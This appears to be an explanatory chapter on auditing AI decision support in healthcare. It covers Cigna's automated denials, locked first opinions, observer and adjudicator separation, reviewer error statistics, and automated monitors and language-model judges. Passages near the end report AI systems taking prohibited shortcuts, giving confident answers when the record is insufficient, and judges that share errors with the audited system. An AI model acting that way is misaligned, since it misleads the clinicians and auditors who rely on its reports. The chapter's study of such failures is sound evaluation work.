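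ProPublica's article doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time. If the figure is the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it, it leaves out any time a doctor spent studying the coverage policy beforehand. But that omission would help Cigna's case only if a doctor could decide each claim from the policy alone.

Both sides accept that a doctor signs the denials, but they disagree about what the signature means and what the doctor has seen. Confirming that a diagnosis isn't on a list takes very little time, especially if software has already compared the codes. To judge whether a test was medically necessary for a particular patient, a doctor normally needs the patient's record. ProPublica describes a man who received a letter denying coverage of a $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary. An outside doctor later read his record and decided that the test had been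 justified, and Cigna paid. An attestation that listed what the signing doctor had looked at would have shown from the start whether it included the man's record.

Cigna members sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case but allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members and broken California's unfair competition law to proceed. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer said that the company sends a separate letter for every PxDx denial and had none for these three. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence for this. An auditor who has to rely on the audited party to say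 which entries exist is in the same weak position as a patient when only the insurer holds the records.

The case is still undecided. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 2027.

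An employer can also use time records to push doctors to review cases faster. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracks every minute its doctors spend on decisions. Debby Day, a former medical director, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been finding errors in patients' files, including wrong names and wrong body parts. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and Day corrected this before it led to a denial. The time she spent on that correction would count against her on a chart of cases per hour. A hospital that logs viewing times for audits should therefore keep individual doctors' times away from the managers who set their workload.

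### Locking the first opinion

A log can show that a doctor saw the AI's advice and then agreed with it. It can't show whether she would have reached the same conclusion without it. The hospital can find out by recording her opinion first:

1. The doctor opens the case without the AI output.
2. She enters her opinion, such as "no fracture".
3. The software saves the opinion with the time and locks it.
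4. The AI output appears.
5. She keeps or changes her opinion, and signs the final version.

Suppose doctors read 1,000 X-rays in this way, and the AI is wrong on 40 of them. The doctors' final opinions are also wrong on 22 of those. Without first opinions, an auditor might blame over-reliance for all 22. The locked first opinions show the doctors were already wrong on 14 before they saw the AI result, and switched from right to wrong on only 8. The wrong advice therefore misled them in 8 of the 26 cases they had first read correctly, or 31%.

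The same records show how much the AI helped. Suppose the doctors were wrong at first on 50 of the 960 X-rays that the AI got right, and corrected 35 of these after seeing its result. The AI would then have led doctors to correct 35 errors and make 8. If auditors counted only the 8 errors, the hospital might withdraw software that makes its doctors more accurate overall.

The design clearly makes audits more informative, but there is less evidence that it protects doctors from bad advice. The physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues all answered before seeing the AI's answer, yet many still gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. The study can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer immediately.

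If a locked opinion takes 20 seconds to enter, a hospital with 50,000 X-rays a year needs about 280 extra hours of doctors' time. Locking opinions for a random 5% of cases would take about 14 hours. But a doctor notices when the software asks her to commit to an opinion first, so she may take more care with those cases than with the other 95%. The sample would then not show how doctors usually work.

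The method doesn't suit every kind of software. A sepsis alert is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody is thinking about, so delaying it until someone has entered an opinion would be dangerous. Recording a first opinion takes almost no extra work when a language model comments on a clinician's notes, as the tool at Penda Health in Nairobi does. The clinician has already typed her findings and plan, so the software only has to save that draft before it shows a comment.

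Doctors can also defeat the lock. If "no fracture" is the quickest option, a busy doctor may choose it every time just to see the AI result. The auditor can recognise this from first opinions that are entered within two seconds, before the image is open, or that miss nearly all the fractures later confirmed by other means. Other parts of the software can also reveal the AI result. For example, if the software moves suspicious X-rays to the top of the worklist, the doctor can guess the result from a patient's position in the list.

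### Idle screens and the four-hour target

If the log shows that an image was open for 45 seconds, the doctor may have studied it, or she may have been answering a nurse's question. Long viewing times are especially hard to interpret, because eleven minutes could mean a difficult case or a phone call. Scrolling and zooming are somewhat better evidence because they show that someone was using the image, but a doctor can zoom in on a hip without thinking about what she sees.

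A hospital might respond with a minimum reading time, for example by disabling the sign button for the first 30 seconds. The screen then has to stay open for 30 seconds, but the doctor can spend that time writing another patient's note. If she waits each time, the waits add up to an hour for 120 results in a shift, including results that she could properly check in ten seconds. This gives her a good reason to let the screen sit idle. Once she does, the log becomes less useful, because a two-second view used to be strong evidence that she hadn't reviewed the result, and now careless reviews last at least 30 seconds, as careful ones do.

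Emergency departments in the UK have a similar problem. After the health service set a target of admitting, transferring or discharging nearly all patients within four hours of arrival, recorded departure times bunched just under four hours. This can happen because staff hurry to move patients as the deadline approaches, which changes their care for better or worse, or because someone enters 3 hours 58 minutes for a patient who left later, which changes only the record.

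The bunching alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. An auditor needs a second timestamp from a source that isn't used to measure performance against the target. If a patient's recorded departure is 3 hours 58 minutes, but a blood pressure monitor in the emergency department took his reading at 4 hours 25 minutes, the departure time is probably false. If the ward recorded his arrival at 4 hours 5 minutes, staff probably did move him just in time.

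An auditor can look for the same pattern in viewing times. Suppose that before a 30-second rule, doctors signed 300 of 1,000 results in under 30 seconds. After the rule, they sign none that fast, but 290 in 30 to 32 seconds. Most of those doctors were probably waiting until they could sign. To test whether the rule improved their reviews, the auditor can enter prepared X-rays with a wrong AI result before and after the change. If doctors catch 60% of the wrong results both times, the extra seconds have made no measurable difference.

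## Separating observers from adjudicators

Logs and prepared X-rays supply facts, but someone still has to decide whether a doctor's review was good enough. If the same person gathers the facts and judges them, her first impression can steer what she looks for next. An auditor who suspects carelessness may search the log for more signs of it and never check whether the image viewer was down that night. Some audits therefore split the work between an observer, who collects the facts of a case without judging them, and an adjudicator, who uses those facts to decide whether the care met the standard.

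### The missed hip fracture, divided between three people

Suppose the hospital's standard for hip X-rays requires the doctor to open every view before she signs, and to order a further scan if the patient can't put weight on the leg, even if the X-ray looks clear.

The observer fills in the same template for every case. For the woman with Paget's disease, her packet contains both X-ray views, the triage nurse's note about her left leg, the AI result with the time it appeared on screen, the log of what the doctor opened, and the doctor's note as it stood when she signed it. The observer writes "one of two views opened, for four seconds", not "barely looked". The observer also leaves out the doctor's name and everything that happened after the patient went home, including her return six days later.

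The adjudicator compares the packet with the standard. The doctor opened one view and ordered no scan, so she failed both requirements. She would have failed them even if the patient had only had a bruise.

A third person, such as the head of patient safety, decides on remedies. She sees the names, the outcomes and all the other verdicts. If eleven doctors skipped the second view, she should probably change how the viewer displays it rather than retrain one of them. Keeping this decision away from the adjudicator also protects the verdict, because an adjudicator who knows that a "fail" means two hours of retraining for a colleague may be tempted to pass a borderline case.

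The Ottawa Hospital in Canada divided the work similarly when it reviewed 480 deaths from three months of 2013 (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*). A nurse and a physician independently summarised each patient's record, and another physician merged the two summaries into an abstract that contained no statements about whether the care was appropriate. Four physicians, drawn at random from a panel of 13, then rated from 0 to 100 how preventable the death was. The separation was incomplete because the abstracts described every aspect of care that the first reviewers thought could have been better, which gave the raters a strong hint, and because the raters knew that every patient had died.

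### What to hide from the adjudicator

Doctors judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the versions into two sets and didn't tell the anaesthetists what the study was about. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury was made temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs, so some cases are apparently less open to it.

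In an audit of AI advice, this bias would make the doctor who missed the fracture look worse than a colleague who was equally careless with a luckier patient. Cases like the colleague's are the bigger problem for the audit, because most patients do well and an adjudicator who knows the outcomes will tend to excuse most of the careless reviews she reads.

In a case commentary, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends that people who classify diagnostic mistakes not know the outcome. It notes that radiologists read a chest X-ray differently when they know what happened to the patient. If the hospital sends an adjudicator only cases that went wrong, she can guess the outcome even when it has been removed from the packet. The hospital therefore has to include cases that ended well, which a random sample already does.

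Loyalty to colleagues is another source of bias. Infection Control Today's *Researchers Caution Against Bias in Hand Hygiene Compliance Reporting* (2010) describes a study by Sorabh Dhar and colleagues of 6,984 hand washing observations on 19 units at two Michigan hospitals. Observers who worked on the unit they were watching reported 79% compliance, and observers from elsewhere reported 58.6%. Pan and colleagues found a gap of about the same size in Taiwan between ward staff and infection control nurses. All the Michigan observers were undercover, so staff can't have changed their behaviour because they knew which group was watching. But the two groups may have watched different occasions, and Dhar and colleagues think that unstandardised methods contributed to the variation. Loyalty may therefore account for only part of the 20-point gap in Michigan. *Observational bias within a hospital-wide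 hand hygiene program* (2021) reports a much smaller gap, with healthcare workers recording 97% compliance for their own professional group and observers from other groups recording 92%.

The people in these studies were observers, so a blinded adjudicator would not have corrected their figures. If a friend of the doctor assembles the packet, the bias enters before the adjudicator sees it. The observer should therefore come from outside the audited department, or take as many facts as possible straight from the log. In a small hospital, the adjudicator may recognise a colleague's writing style in the note. Two hospitals could avoid this by exchanging packets.

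Anchoring on the AI's answer is the bias most specific to this kind of audit, and the one with the least evidence. Nobody appears to have tested whether adjudicators are prone to it, and the nearest evidence concerns clinicians at work. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical notes. Some of those clinicians might have made the same mistake without the AI, as the family doctors in Spain often did when its suggestion was hidden. Still, adjudicators usually have the same training as the clinicians they judge, so they are probably prone to anchoring too.

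She can't stay blind to the AI output throughout, because she has to judge what the doctor did with it. But the hospital can reveal the case in stages:

1. The adjudicator sees the X-ray and the symptoms, without the AI result or the doctor's conclusion. She records what she would have concluded, and the software locks her answer.
2. She sees the AI result, the log and the doctor's note, and judges whether the doctor met the standard. The software locks this verdict too.
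3. She learns the outcome and records whether she would now judge differently.

The last step is optional, but it measures hindsight bias directly. If adjudicators want to change 15% of their passes to fails once they know the outcome, the hospital learns how much harsher an unblinded audit might have been.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Drug trials have long used separate adjudicators. When a hospital reports that a trial patient had a heart attack, a committee of outside specialists often reviews the records and decides whether it was one. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou et al., Cochrane, 2016) combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients in which both local staff and a committee had judged the same subjective outcome. Dividing the odds ratio for the treatment effect based on local staff's judgments by the one based on the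 committee's gave an average of 1.00 (95% confidence interval, 0.97 to 1.04), so on average the committees made no difference to the estimated treatment effect.

This is weaker evidence against separation than it looks, because the local staff in 35 of the 47 trials were already blinded to which treatment the patient had received. In two trials the staff were unblinded, and the committee judged events identified independently of them. The ratio there was 0.76, so the benefit of the new treatment looked larger in the staff's judgments than in the committee's, though with only two trials the interval runs from 0.48 to 1.12. In the other ten, unblinded staff chose which events the committee saw, and the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27). The differences between the three groups are unlikely to be due to chance (*P* = 0.03). Cochrane concludes that committees may matter most when local staff are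 unblinded and misclassification is likely.

Other evidence on blinding is mixed. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* cites a review in which unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average. But *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* reports only a slight difference between local and central reviewers on whether a cancer had progressed, and none on whether it had responded to treatment. A hospital department that audits its own use of AI is like the unblinded staff in these trials, because it knows the doctors and often the outcomes.

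Trials also compare two groups of patients, so errors that affect both groups alike don't create a difference between them. An audit reports a failure rate, which those errors distort. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes a European stroke trial in which local and central assessors disagreed on 25.8% of patients' disability scores, but the estimated effects of the three treatments were nearly the same with either set of scores. In an audit, changing a quarter of the verdicts would matter a great deal, especially to the doctors concerned.

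### How often reviewers agree

In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) had 30 American and Canadian physicians read the same 319 reports about patients who developed problems after leaving hospital. Each physician rated whether medical care had caused the problem. The most lenient physician blamed the care in 22 cases and the strictest in 218. All 30 blamed the disease in only seven cases, and they never all blamed the care. Neither years in practice nor experience of reviewing records explained the differences.

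The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two adjudicators read 100 cases and each fails 10 of them. Both fail 4 of the same cases and both pass 84, so they agree on 88%, but two people who each failed 10 cases at random would agree on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

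In Forster and colleagues' study, the median kappa between two physicians was 0.26, and pairs ranged from −0.07 to 0.62. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* reports similar figures for three reviewers in another Canadian study. They agreed on 52% to 75% of cases, with kappas of 0.14 to 0.33. After they re-rated cases, agreement rose to at least 85% and kappa to at least 0.62. They may have understood the question better, or some may have deferred to others, and kappa can't distinguish the two.

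Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Take two adjudicators who each catch 70% of failures and pass 95% of sound cases, and whose errors are independent. If half of the cases contain a failure, their kappa is about 0.45. If 2% do, it is about 0.14, although neither adjudicator has become worse. An auditor should therefore report kappa together with the share of cases that each adjudicator failed, and be wary of comparing kappas from different audits.

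Reviewers agree more on what happened than on whether someone could have prevented it. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study of patients who died in hospital, found good agreement on whether medical care had harmed the patient but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable. At the Ottawa Hospital, where raters judged only preventability, the reliability of a single rater was 0.14 on a scale similar to kappa. These results favour a standard with narrow questions. "Did the doctor open both views before signing?" needs no adjudicator if the log is sound, and "Did the symptoms call for a further scan?" is easier to answer consistently than "Was the review adequate?"

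### How reviewer errors distort the failure rate

Suppose 2% of cases contain a failure, and the adjudicator has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. In other words, she flags 70% of the failures and passes 95% of the sound cases. In 10,000 cases she would produce these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a failure | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
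| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

She flags 630 cases (6.3%), more than three times the true failure rate. Only 140 of those flags (22%) are right. As with an alert for a rare disease, most of the flags are false because sound cases outnumber failures by 49 to 1.

These assumptions about her accuracy are generous. Forster and colleagues had no independent record of the truth, so they used the pattern of agreement among the 30 physicians to estimate an average sensitivity of 64% and specificity of 83%. With those figures she would flag about 18% of cases, and only one flag in 14 would be right. The physicians had a harder question to answer than whether a doctor followed a written rule, so an audit with a clear standard should be more accurate.

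Kobewka and colleagues warn that unreliable reviewers inflate estimates of rare events in this way, and that most studies of preventable deaths haven't allowed for it. They mention one exception, a 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer subtitled "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". Its estimate of preventable deaths fell drastically once Hayward and Hofer corrected for disagreement between reviewers and excluded patients who would probably have died within three months anyway.

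If the auditor knows the adjudicator's sensitivity and specificity, she can work back to the true rate. The flagged share is the failures correctly flagged plus the sound cases wrongly flagged:

**flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who proposed it:

**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

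In the example, this is (0.063 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.013 / 0.65, which is 2%.

The auditor can estimate the two inputs by mixing packets with known answers into the adjudicator's pile. But the correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If the adjudicator passes 190 of 200 sound test packets, her specificity is 95%, give or take about 3 points. At 92%, the corrected failure rate would be below zero, and at 98% it would be about 6%, so the auditor learns very little. The correction works much better when failures are common. If doctors fail to review the advice properly in 30% of cases, the same uncertainty about specificity gives a range of about 27% to 33%.

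Reviewer errors also make differences between hospitals look smaller. If one hospital has failures in 2% of cases and another in 4%, the same adjudicator will flag 6.3% and 7.6%. The second hospital's failure rate is twice the first's, but its flagged rate is only about a fifth higher. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, show that adjudication errors multiply the difference between two groups in a trial by the same factor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.65 for this adjudicator.

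The correction improves only the estimate of the overall rate. The hospital still doesn't know which 140 of the 630 flags are right, and nobody should retrain a doctor on a flag with a 22% chance of being right. To make individual flags more reliable, the hospital needs more adjudicators. If three judge each case independently and the majority decides, they will flag about 157 of the 200 failures and only 71 sound cases, which raises the share of correct flags from 22% to 69%.

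Using several adjudicators reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. Kahan and colleagues calculate that three assessors who each wrongly report an event in 10% of cases without one will do so by majority vote in 2.8% if their errors are independent, but still in 10% if they always err together. They find little benefit in using more than three. They also warn that a group discussion can make errors more alike if a dominant member sways the rest, so adjudicators should record their verdicts before they talk.

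### The audit at the British Columbia Cancer Registry

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes one of the few blinded audits of a medical AI system in routine use. The system sorts pathology reports for a registry and gives no advice about a patient's care, so it isn't decision support. But the audit's design would suit imaging software or any other tool whose output is a category.

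The registry records reportable tumours in the Canadian province. Older software with fixed rules flags about 127,000 pathology reports a year as reportable, and about 38,000 of these flags are wrong, so experts had to check every one. The registry trained a language model to do this sorting. On test data the model correctly classified 98% of the reportable tumours and 90% of the others, which met the registry's benchmark.

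For the audit, the experts had one minute to read each report in a random sample, on a screen that hid whether either program had already classified it. Gondara and colleagues treated the audit like a clinical trial that tests whether two treatments are equivalent. They set a margin of 2 percentage points, assumed that experts are right 98% of the time, and calculated that they needed 1,506 reports.

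In real use, the model was 85% accurate for reportable tumours and 70% accurate for non-reportable ones. Gondara and colleagues traced this to two causes. They had deliberately included many rare kinds of non-reportable tumour in the training data, so it didn't resemble the normal mix of reports. They had also tuned the model's cut-offs to a validation set, and these didn't suit the live reports. They retrained a simpler pair of models on 40,000 randomly selected reports, and a second audit found that accuracy now matched the test results.

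The blinding was probably important. An expert who had one minute per report and could see the model's answer would have had good reason to accept it, and the audit might then have confirmed the 98%. But Gondara and colleagues didn't run an unblinded version for comparison.

The audit has two weaknesses. It counts the expert as right whenever she and the model disagree, although its design assumes that experts are wrong 2% of the time, which is as large as the margin. Expert error can't explain a drop of 13 points, but it could matter when a model is close to passing. The audit also sampled only from reports that the older software had flagged, so it couldn't reveal tumours that the software had missed.

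The registry now spreads the sample over twelve months, at about 126 reports a month, which take an expert roughly two hours. This gives the staff an early warning if accuracy drops.

### Judging a decision by what was known at the time

A pathology report is complete when the expert reads it, but a patient's record grows from day to day. An adjudicator who reads the whole record may blame a doctor or an AI system for ignoring a blood result that arrived the morning after they made the decision.

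In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published ClinTraj, a method designed to prevent this. They replayed 300 patient cases in steps. At each step, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. The cases came from a Chinese cardiology department, a US hospital database and a public set of teaching cases. No patient received care based on the recommendations.

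Three annotators with clinical backgrounds, from a pool of ten, then rated each of the 1,372 decisions in a sample of 300 complete runs. They didn't know which system had made a decision, and they saw none of the later evidence. The final score was the median of the three. If the scores for potential harm differed by at least two levels on a four-level scale, a senior physician decided. Senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the other decisions to check that this rule selected the right ones for their review.

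When runs on the Chinese cases reached an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% of them had included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2% for the US cases and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The systems often left out an urgent action, such as a treatment that should have started on the first day. An audit that checked only the final diagnosis would have passed all these runs.

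The annotators knew each patient's final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues argue that this knowledge exposes risks the doctors missed during care, and they acknowledge the danger of hindsight. An AI model that scored the decisions separately was instructed not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it, and to accept any defensible alternative. These rules are sensible, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether they work. They could have hidden the diagnosis from half the annotators and compared the ratings.

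The exact percentages also depend on annotators who often disagreed. In a pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their kappa for whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16. A single flagged decision makes the whole run count as unsafe, so the chance of wrongly counting a safe run as unsafe grows with the number of decisions. Runs averaged between three and four decisions before the last one. If the final labels wrongly flagged just 5% of safe decisions, about 17% of entirely safe runs would count as unsafe. That error rate would not account for the main finding, but it would make the 55.2% figure less precise than it looks. The AI model rated 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the human labels.

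In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took 150 errors made by the AI system and let it continue from the same point with different feedback. The system corrected the error in 24.8% of cases when told only that its decision had been rejected, and in 73.6% when given an explanation and a corrected action. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within the next two steps in 30.2% of cases after the fuller feedback, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. Hospital staff may respond differently from AI systems, but whoever decides on remedies has good reason to ask the adjudicator for reasons as well as a verdict, and to audit again after the fix.

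The annotators in this experiment worked in stages too. They saw the continuations in random order, labelled only with letters, and did not learn what the correction was until their ratings were locked.

### Context, cost and the observer's choices

Clinicians often object that someone who reads a packet can't understand what happened that night. For example, the doctor may not have opened the second view because she had already phoned a radiologist who was looking at it. Kahan and colleagues accept that staff on site sometimes judge better than outsiders, and they suggest combining one local assessor with two central ones if nobody knows which group is more accurate. That suits a trial in which the local assessor is blinded, but in an audit the local assessor may be judging a friend.

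The hospital can supply the missing context and still keep observers separate from adjudicators. In Ottawa, the nurse who summarised the records interviewed the staff involved whenever a case was unclear. Before anyone has reached a verdict, an observer can likewise ask every doctor in the sample whether the record leaves out anything relevant, and put the answer in the packet. If an adjudicator needs another fact, she can ask the observer for it, and the observer sends it to all the adjudicators on that case.

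Separating the roles can take more staff time overall but less of the physicians' time. Suppose one physician needs 20 minutes to collect the facts of a case and judge it, so 300 cases take 100 hours. If an observer needs 15 minutes per case and two adjudicators need 5 minutes each, the total is 125 hours. A third adjudicator reads only the cases on which the first two disagree. With the error rates used above, that is about one case in ten, which adds less than three hours. The total is over a quarter higher, but the physicians' share falls from 100 hours to about 53, because a nurse or a trained records clerk can do the observer's work. Software that fills in the packet from the log would save more time.

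The adjudicator's dependence on the observer is harder to deal with. If the observer leaves out the triage nurse's note that the patient couldn't stand, no adjudicator can know this, and three adjudicators will agree on the wrong verdict. High agreement doesn't protect against such omissions, because the adjudicators all read the same packet.

The dependence is greatest if the observer also decides which cases are suspicious enough to send on. Kahan and colleagues analyse this arrangement in trials and advise against it unless staff send on everything they can't definitely rule out. If the observer overlooks 30% of failures and the adjudicator misses 30% of those she receives, together they miss 51%. They will also raise very few false alarms, which can make the audit look more accurate than it is. Kahan and colleagues add that the arrangement is inconsistent, because local staff are trusted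 to rule events out but not to confirm them.

The observer should therefore send on every case in the random sample, using a fixed template that the hospital agreed on before the draw. The observer should also attach the original images and log so that an adjudicator can check the summary. Observers need checking too. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, reporting guidance for researchers who review patient records, includes reviewer monitoring among the things they should describe. A hospital could have a second observer build a new packet for a random tenth of the cases and send it to different adjudicators. Some verdicts will change because adjudicators disagree, but if they change clearly more often than they do between two adjudicators who read the same packet, the template leaves the observer too much choice.

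## Automated review of every case

Reviewing a case with an observer and two adjudicators takes about 25 minutes of staff time. A hospital that handles 50,000 cases a year would need roughly 21,000 hours to review them all, so people can read only a few hundred. Software can examine every case, often within a day. It could flag a failure that affects one patient in a thousand without anyone reading 3,000 files, and nobody could steer the review towards favourable cases. However, it is hard to know how often the software's verdicts are right.

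### Five models that vote on each brain scan

Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and radiologists can buy AI that looks for it on CT scans. The hospital sees the product's answer but can't inspect the model or its training data. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe a monitor built at Stanford that needs only the scan and the product's answer:

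1. The commercial detector reports "bleed" or "no bleed".
2. Five other models, which the researchers trained for the same task on 18,370 public scans, each give their own answer.
3. The monitor counts how many of the five agree with the detector.
4. It turns the count into a rating of increased, similar or decreased confidence. A "bleed" result gets the lowest rating if no more than two models agree, and a "no bleed" result only if none do.
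5. The radiologist sees the rating and reads low-confidence scans without relying on the detector.

The researchers tested this on 2,919 Stanford scans, 45% of which showed a bleed, with a detector that the FDA had cleared:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement is a useful warning, since the detector was wrong four times as often when at least one model disagreed with it. But no model disagreed in 138 of its 592 errors (23%). In 117 of those, the detector had reported no bleed, so all six models missed a real one. Most of these 138 errors involved very faint bleeds or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits.

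The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are. For "bleed" results, the gain in accuracy exceeded the rate of false alarms at every prevalence the researchers examined. For "no bleed" results, if 5% of patients have a bleed, close to the rate in Stanford's emergency units, the warnings would raise accuracy by 0.41% and cause false alarms in 1.4% of cases. Fang and colleagues conclude that the false alarms outweigh the gain. That seems too strict, because the radiologist would take three or four unnecessary second looks for each missed bleed corrected. The calculation assumes, however, that the radiologist is always right the second time.

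*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, and that each new use requires labelled scans for training. The monitor also checks only the software, so the vote will not change if a radiologist signs without opening the scan.

### Language models as judges

Advice in free text doesn't lend itself to a vote, but a language model can read the record and judge the case against written criteria. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, measured how well such systems answer audit questions. They applied 25 questions to 30 patients each, for a total of 750 cases, using anonymised records from one academic medical centre. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each case has five steps:

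1. The system receives the question and the patient's identification number.
2. It searches the record with tools that log every request.
3. It looks up the guideline that applies.
4. It answers "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", and cites its evidence.
5. The researchers compare the answer with a reference answer, and a second model checks the log for prohibited shortcuts, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the scan.

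The 16 systems got between 65.3% and 76.1% of the cases right in August 2026. Excluding correct answers that involved a prohibited shortcut lowered their scores by 4.8 to 14.8 points. When the record did not contain enough information to answer the question, the systems still answered "yes" or "no" in 21% to 55% of cases. For example, one patient with liver disease had abdominal fluid that nobody had tested for infection. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them answered that there was no infection.

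The researchers deliberately chose a difficult mix of cases, so a hospital's routine files may be easier. Newer models may also do better. The cost is already low, at $0.20 to $2.05 per case for the ten commercial systems, or about $10,000 to $100,000 for 50,000 cases.

Asking the same model again is a poor way to catch its errors. Five systems answered 148 of the cases three times each and gave the same wrong answer every time in 13.5% to 20.9% of them, depending on the system.

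These scores depend on reference answers that came mostly from AI. Three language models judged each case with the full criteria, and the majority answer became the reference. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three differed. As a check, clinicians reviewed 75 cases and agreed with 64 of the 70 majority answers, including all 46 unanimous ones. But they worked from the three models' reports instead of searching the record themselves, so if all three models had overlooked a blood result, the clinicians would probably have missed it too.

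In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge advice from their AI system, which proposes treatment strategies for lung cancer patients whose other illnesses complicate the choice. They wrote six requirements for each of 48 scenarios before seeing the system's advice. Three language models then decided by majority vote whether the advice met each requirement. Two physicians judged the same 288 requirements without seeing the models' verdicts. The physicians agreed with each other on 67% of the requirements, but each agreed with the models' majority verdict on only 40%.

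The judges could choose among five verdicts, including "needs clinical review", so some of these disagreements may be mild, and nobody established who was right. Still, a hospital that replaced the physicians with the models would have received very different audit results. The choice of model also matters. When the three models separately checked 40 full reports for gaps in the reasoning, one passed 30, another 36 and the third all 40, so the failure rate ranged from zero to 25%.

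The models were better at judging overall quality. Their scores for 120 complete strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with the physicians' ratings of whether each strategy was acceptable. Wang and colleagues conclude that automated checks can find material for clinicians to review but can't replace their judgement.

### Why agreement overstates safety

Developers train different language models on much of the same text. If an outdated dose appears on thousands of web pages, both the model that advises the doctor and the model that judges the advice may learn it. The judge then passes the wrong dose because it matches the answer the judge would have given. So a judge can be accurate overall but of little use on the cases the audited system gets wrong.

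Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice in 500 of 10,000 cases, and an automated judge makes the same mistake in 350 of them and flags the other 150. If the judge raises no false alarms, it agrees with the system in 98.5% of cases, and the hospital may conclude that 1.5% of the advice is wrong when the true figure is 5%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a general benchmark, each model acting as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. A hospital should therefore avoid a judge from the same company as the system under audit.

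Adding judges helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The formula used above for the Danish inspections gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), so the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors overlapped even more among the most accurate models they tested, including models from different companies.

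Shared training is probably not the only cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that both made many of the same errors. It lists possible reasons, including shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria and unwritten conventions, but the data could not separate them. Some cases are also hard enough that six models with nothing in common might all make the same mistake, such as missing a barely visible bleed. It is unclear how much the models in the Stanford study had in common, because the researchers don't know whether the commercial developer had used the same public scans.

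The overlap can also affect research on judges. In CliniCARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that produced the reference answers. It also checked for shortcuts and had the highest accuracy of the systems tested. Chatrath and colleagues point out that its vote made no difference in the 556 cases on which all three models agreed, but the models would also agree if they made the same error.

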